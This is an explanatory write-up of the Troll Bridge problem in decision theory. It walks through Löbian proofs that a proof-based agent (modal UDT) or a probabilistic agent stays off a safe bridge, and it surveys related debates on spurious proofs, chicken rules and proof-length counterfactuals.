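If PA is sound, the bridge is safe, and a program that always crosses gets 10. Suppose modal UDT has the outcomes 10, 0 and −10 on its list, and crossing is the first action it checks. Let φ be the statement "if the agent crosses, U() = −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves φ and that the agent crosses.
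2. PA can prove from U's code that staying off yields 0, so the agent's search never goes past that proof. To cross, the agent must first have found a proof that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. Either proof conflicts with φ about the payoff. Together they show that the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that it doesn't.
4. PA then also proves that crossing yields 10, because anything follows from a false premise. This is the first proof the agent looks for, so PA can prove that the agent finds it and crosses.
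5. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and U() = −10.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, so it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

So PA proves that crossing leads to disaster. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10 or 0, because steps 3 to 5 would then produce a contradiction. The best outcome the agent can prove is 0, from staying off, so it stays off.

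The proof in *Troll Bridge* applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general. The version above avoids the problem by making the assumption part of φ, so no assumption is still open at step 6.

Eisenstat's original presentation, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no bridge or troll, and its argument uses Gödel's second theorem. In terms of the bridge, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gets the good payoff. The argument adds to PA the axiom "the agent crosses and the bridge holds". The bridge holds only if PA is consistent, and the agent crosses only if its search for a proof succeeds, in which case PA proves that the agent crosses and gets the good payoff. The enlarged system can combine these facts to prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's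 theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves the axiom false.

### The search order and the troll's rule

The basic troll doesn't stop every version of modal UDT. If the agent considers staying off the bridge before it considers crossing, it crosses safely. The table shows both versions. Its last column covers a different troll, which destroys the bridge if the agent crosses despite a PA proof that it won't.

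| Stage | Crossing first, basic troll | Staying off first, basic troll | Staying off first, new troll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | crosses, −10 | stays off, 0 | stays off, 0 |
| 1 | stays off, 0 | crosses, 10 | crosses, −10 |
| 2 and later | stays off, 0 | crosses, 10 | stays off, 0 |

In the first column, the agent crosses only at stage 0, where PA is inconsistent, so PA can prove that crossing yields −10. In the second column, it crosses only at stages where PA is consistent, so PA proves that crossing yields 10.

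A reply under *Troll Bridge* argues that the Löbian proof works for any search order. For the agent in the second column, that argument requires PA to prove that the agent crosses, but it shows only that PA proves that PA proves this, which is weaker.

In the same discussion, a reader objected that the argument seems to depend heavily on the agent's code, since it fails if the default action is to cross. Demski answered that an agent shouldn't be sensible only for some settings of its default, and that the troll's rule can change to match the agent. Fallenstein studied a world with one such rule, shown in the last column, and proved that modal UDT concludes that crossing is bad and stays off the bridge. The agent crosses only at stage 1, because it has a spurious proof that crossing yields 10.

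The basic problem is provably fair, because U depends only on the agent's action and on whether PA is consistent. In line with the optimality result, modal UDT with PA+1 can prove that the bridge is safe, and it crosses. A troll that checked the consistency of PA+1 would stop that agent too, if the agent tried crossing first. The problem in the last column isn't provably fair, since the troll's rule depends on what PA proves about the agent. But if PA is sound, any agent that crosses gets 10 there as well, because PA never proves that an agent won't cross when it does.

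### Whether the agent has made a mistake

Demski accepts that a proof-based agent might reasonably stay off the bridge. The bridge is safe only if the agent's own logic is consistent, and the agent can't prove that. But Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have collapsed. One would expect the agent to have no idea what would happen if it crossed.

Nothing in the proofs signals that the agent might choose badly in the bridge problem. Each action has exactly one provable payoff, PA doesn't rule out either action, and the agent's choice is correct according to those payoffs. When modal UDT has to bet on the consistency of PA, by contrast, one of the bets may have no provable payoff, which at least signals that the agent might choose badly.

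One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane when put in ordinary language. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved its own consistency. But only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent had better not cross. This is a good description of the agent in the first column of the table. Anyone who knows its code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect the bridge to blow up.

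It is debatable whether an agent should use the same inference when deciding what to do. Eisenstat calls the inference "causally backwards" because the successful proof search causes the agent to cross, while the proof goes from the crossing back to the search. In a causal model, one works out an action's effects by cutting the links between the action and its causes and following only the links to its effects. Eisenstat concludes that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent of this method.

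Demski compares the agent to an evidential theorist in the smoking lesion puzzle, where a lesion causes cancer and makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. The evidential theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Similarly, crossing would be a sign that PA is inconsistent, and the agent stays off the bridge as if that could make PA consistent. Both the agent and the theorist treat an action as new information and work out what the world is like given that information.

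Demski also draws a comparison with chess. A player considering a queen sacrifice has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is bad, rather than reason that only bad players sacrifice their queens, that a bad player would spoil the attack that follows, and that the sacrifice must therefore fail.

This is a strong objection to using "provably leads to" as the meaning of "would lead to", but a replacement can't ban all inferences from an action to earlier events. A proof-based agent one-boxes because it infers from its choice what the predictor has already put in box B. That inference goes from the agent's output to another run of the same program, whereas the inference on the bridge goes from the output to the search that produced it. A new definition would have to exclude the second inference but allow the first, though a causal theorist would reject both.

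### Agents that weigh risks

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not always solve the problem. An agent that is 99% sure of its own consistency should cross if the gain is large enough compared with the loss, but *Troll Bridge* describes an agent of this kind that still stays off the bridge.

This agent gives probability 1 to anything its logic proves and probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It normally takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. Its version of the chicken rule makes it take any action that it gives probability 0. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

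1. Suppose that the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses.
2. Because of that proof, the agent expects −10 from crossing, which is less than the 0 it expects from staying off. It can't have crossed for the higher expected payoff.
3. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, so the troll destroys the bridge.
4. This shows that if the logic proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing yields −10.

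The agent is now certain that the bridge would fall, so it stays off. The same argument would keep it off even if a fall lost it only 0.000001 and a safe crossing still gained it 10. In that case the decision itself looks like a mistake, because the agent has stopped weighing the risk.

A reader objected that an agent with limited computing power might never find the proof, and could then cross because it expects to gain. Demski replied that "provable" has to mean "provable within the agent's search". Under some further assumptions, Demski added, the argument should still work if it uses Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited searches.

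Experience doesn't reliably help either. Suppose an agent that uses a logical inductor faces the bridge repeatedly and occasionally acts at random to learn. The troll counts crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason. *Troll Bridge* states without proof that this agent may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian argument and stop crossing. A typical reinforcement learner doesn't reason about proofs, so it can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good.

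Probabilities do help with a related difficulty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, for example when they can trust their future selves. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must first prove that their actions meet some standard. Stuart Armstrong noticed that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and the paper sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several updateless ones.

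### Looking for a better notion of consequence

The probabilistic agent still needs a chicken rule, and so does modal UDT, which has one built into its search. *Troll Bridge* describes the result as a catch-22, because agents without the rule are misled by spurious proofs that an action is bad, as in the choice between $5 and $10, while agents with it are misled by the proof about the bridge. Demski considers spurious proofs much more common, so dropping the rule would make matters worse unless something replaced it.

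One proposed replacement used the lengths of proofs. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if there is a short proof that a supposition leads to one consequence, and any proof that it leads to the opposite consequence is much longer or doesn't exist, then the first consequence is what would really happen. Eisenstat designed the example behind the troll story to refute this conjecture. PA proves that crossing leads to the bad payoff and doesn't prove that it leads to the good one, so the conjecture wrongly implies that crossing would be disastrous.

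Eisenstat also gives a version in which the agent searches only proofs up to length n, and PA proves both that crossing is bad and that crossing yields the good payoff. The length of the proof that crossing is bad grows like log n. PA can prove that crossing yields the good payoff by tracing the agent's whole run and showing that it doesn't cross. The agent would cross if it found such a proof, so every such proof must be longer than n, which is much longer than the misleading proof that crossing is bad.

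*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a revised conjecture, which came out of conversations with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. The revised conjecture uses proof length to measure how far a statement is from a set of axioms. Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too.

In a later discussion under *Troll Bridge*, Demski suggests that agents should learn from experience what their actions would lead to, instead of deducing it. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely would expect to cross this one safely, even if it could prove otherwise. A reader worries that an AI that ignores conclusive evidence here might also ignore it elsewhere. Demski replies that any agent that gets across must have some expectations that conflict with what it can prove, and that its expectations only need to be accurate for the actions it takes.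 Demski also allows that the problem may be too hard, in which case agents that reason logically will remain vulnerable to it.
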